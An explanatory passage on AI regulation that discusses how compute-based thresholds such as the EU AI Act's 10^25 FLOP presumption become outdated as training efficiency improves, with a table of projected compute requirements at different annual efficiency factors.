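Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 used about that much. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute and stay below the threshold.

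The table starts from an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Annual factor | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Catch-up rates are appropriate here because the question is how soon others can match an existing ability. The table therefore includes Scher's 60-fold rate, but that rate can't last. After five years at that rate, matching a leading language model of 2023 would take about a twentieth of the compute that AlexNet needed in 2012.

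To keep the threshold covering the same ability, regulators would have to divide it by the annual factor every year. At 3-fold a year, it would fall to 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years, well below the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The law would also apply to many models trained with less efficient methods and with much weaker abilities. Barnett argues that governments may be unable to monitor all the hardware that could produce dangerous abilities if those abilities take little enough compute.

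A fixed threshold might become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, developers who stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP would benefit less from better methods. But developers can add abilities after the main training run with very little compute, which would barely change the total counted toward a threshold based on training compute.
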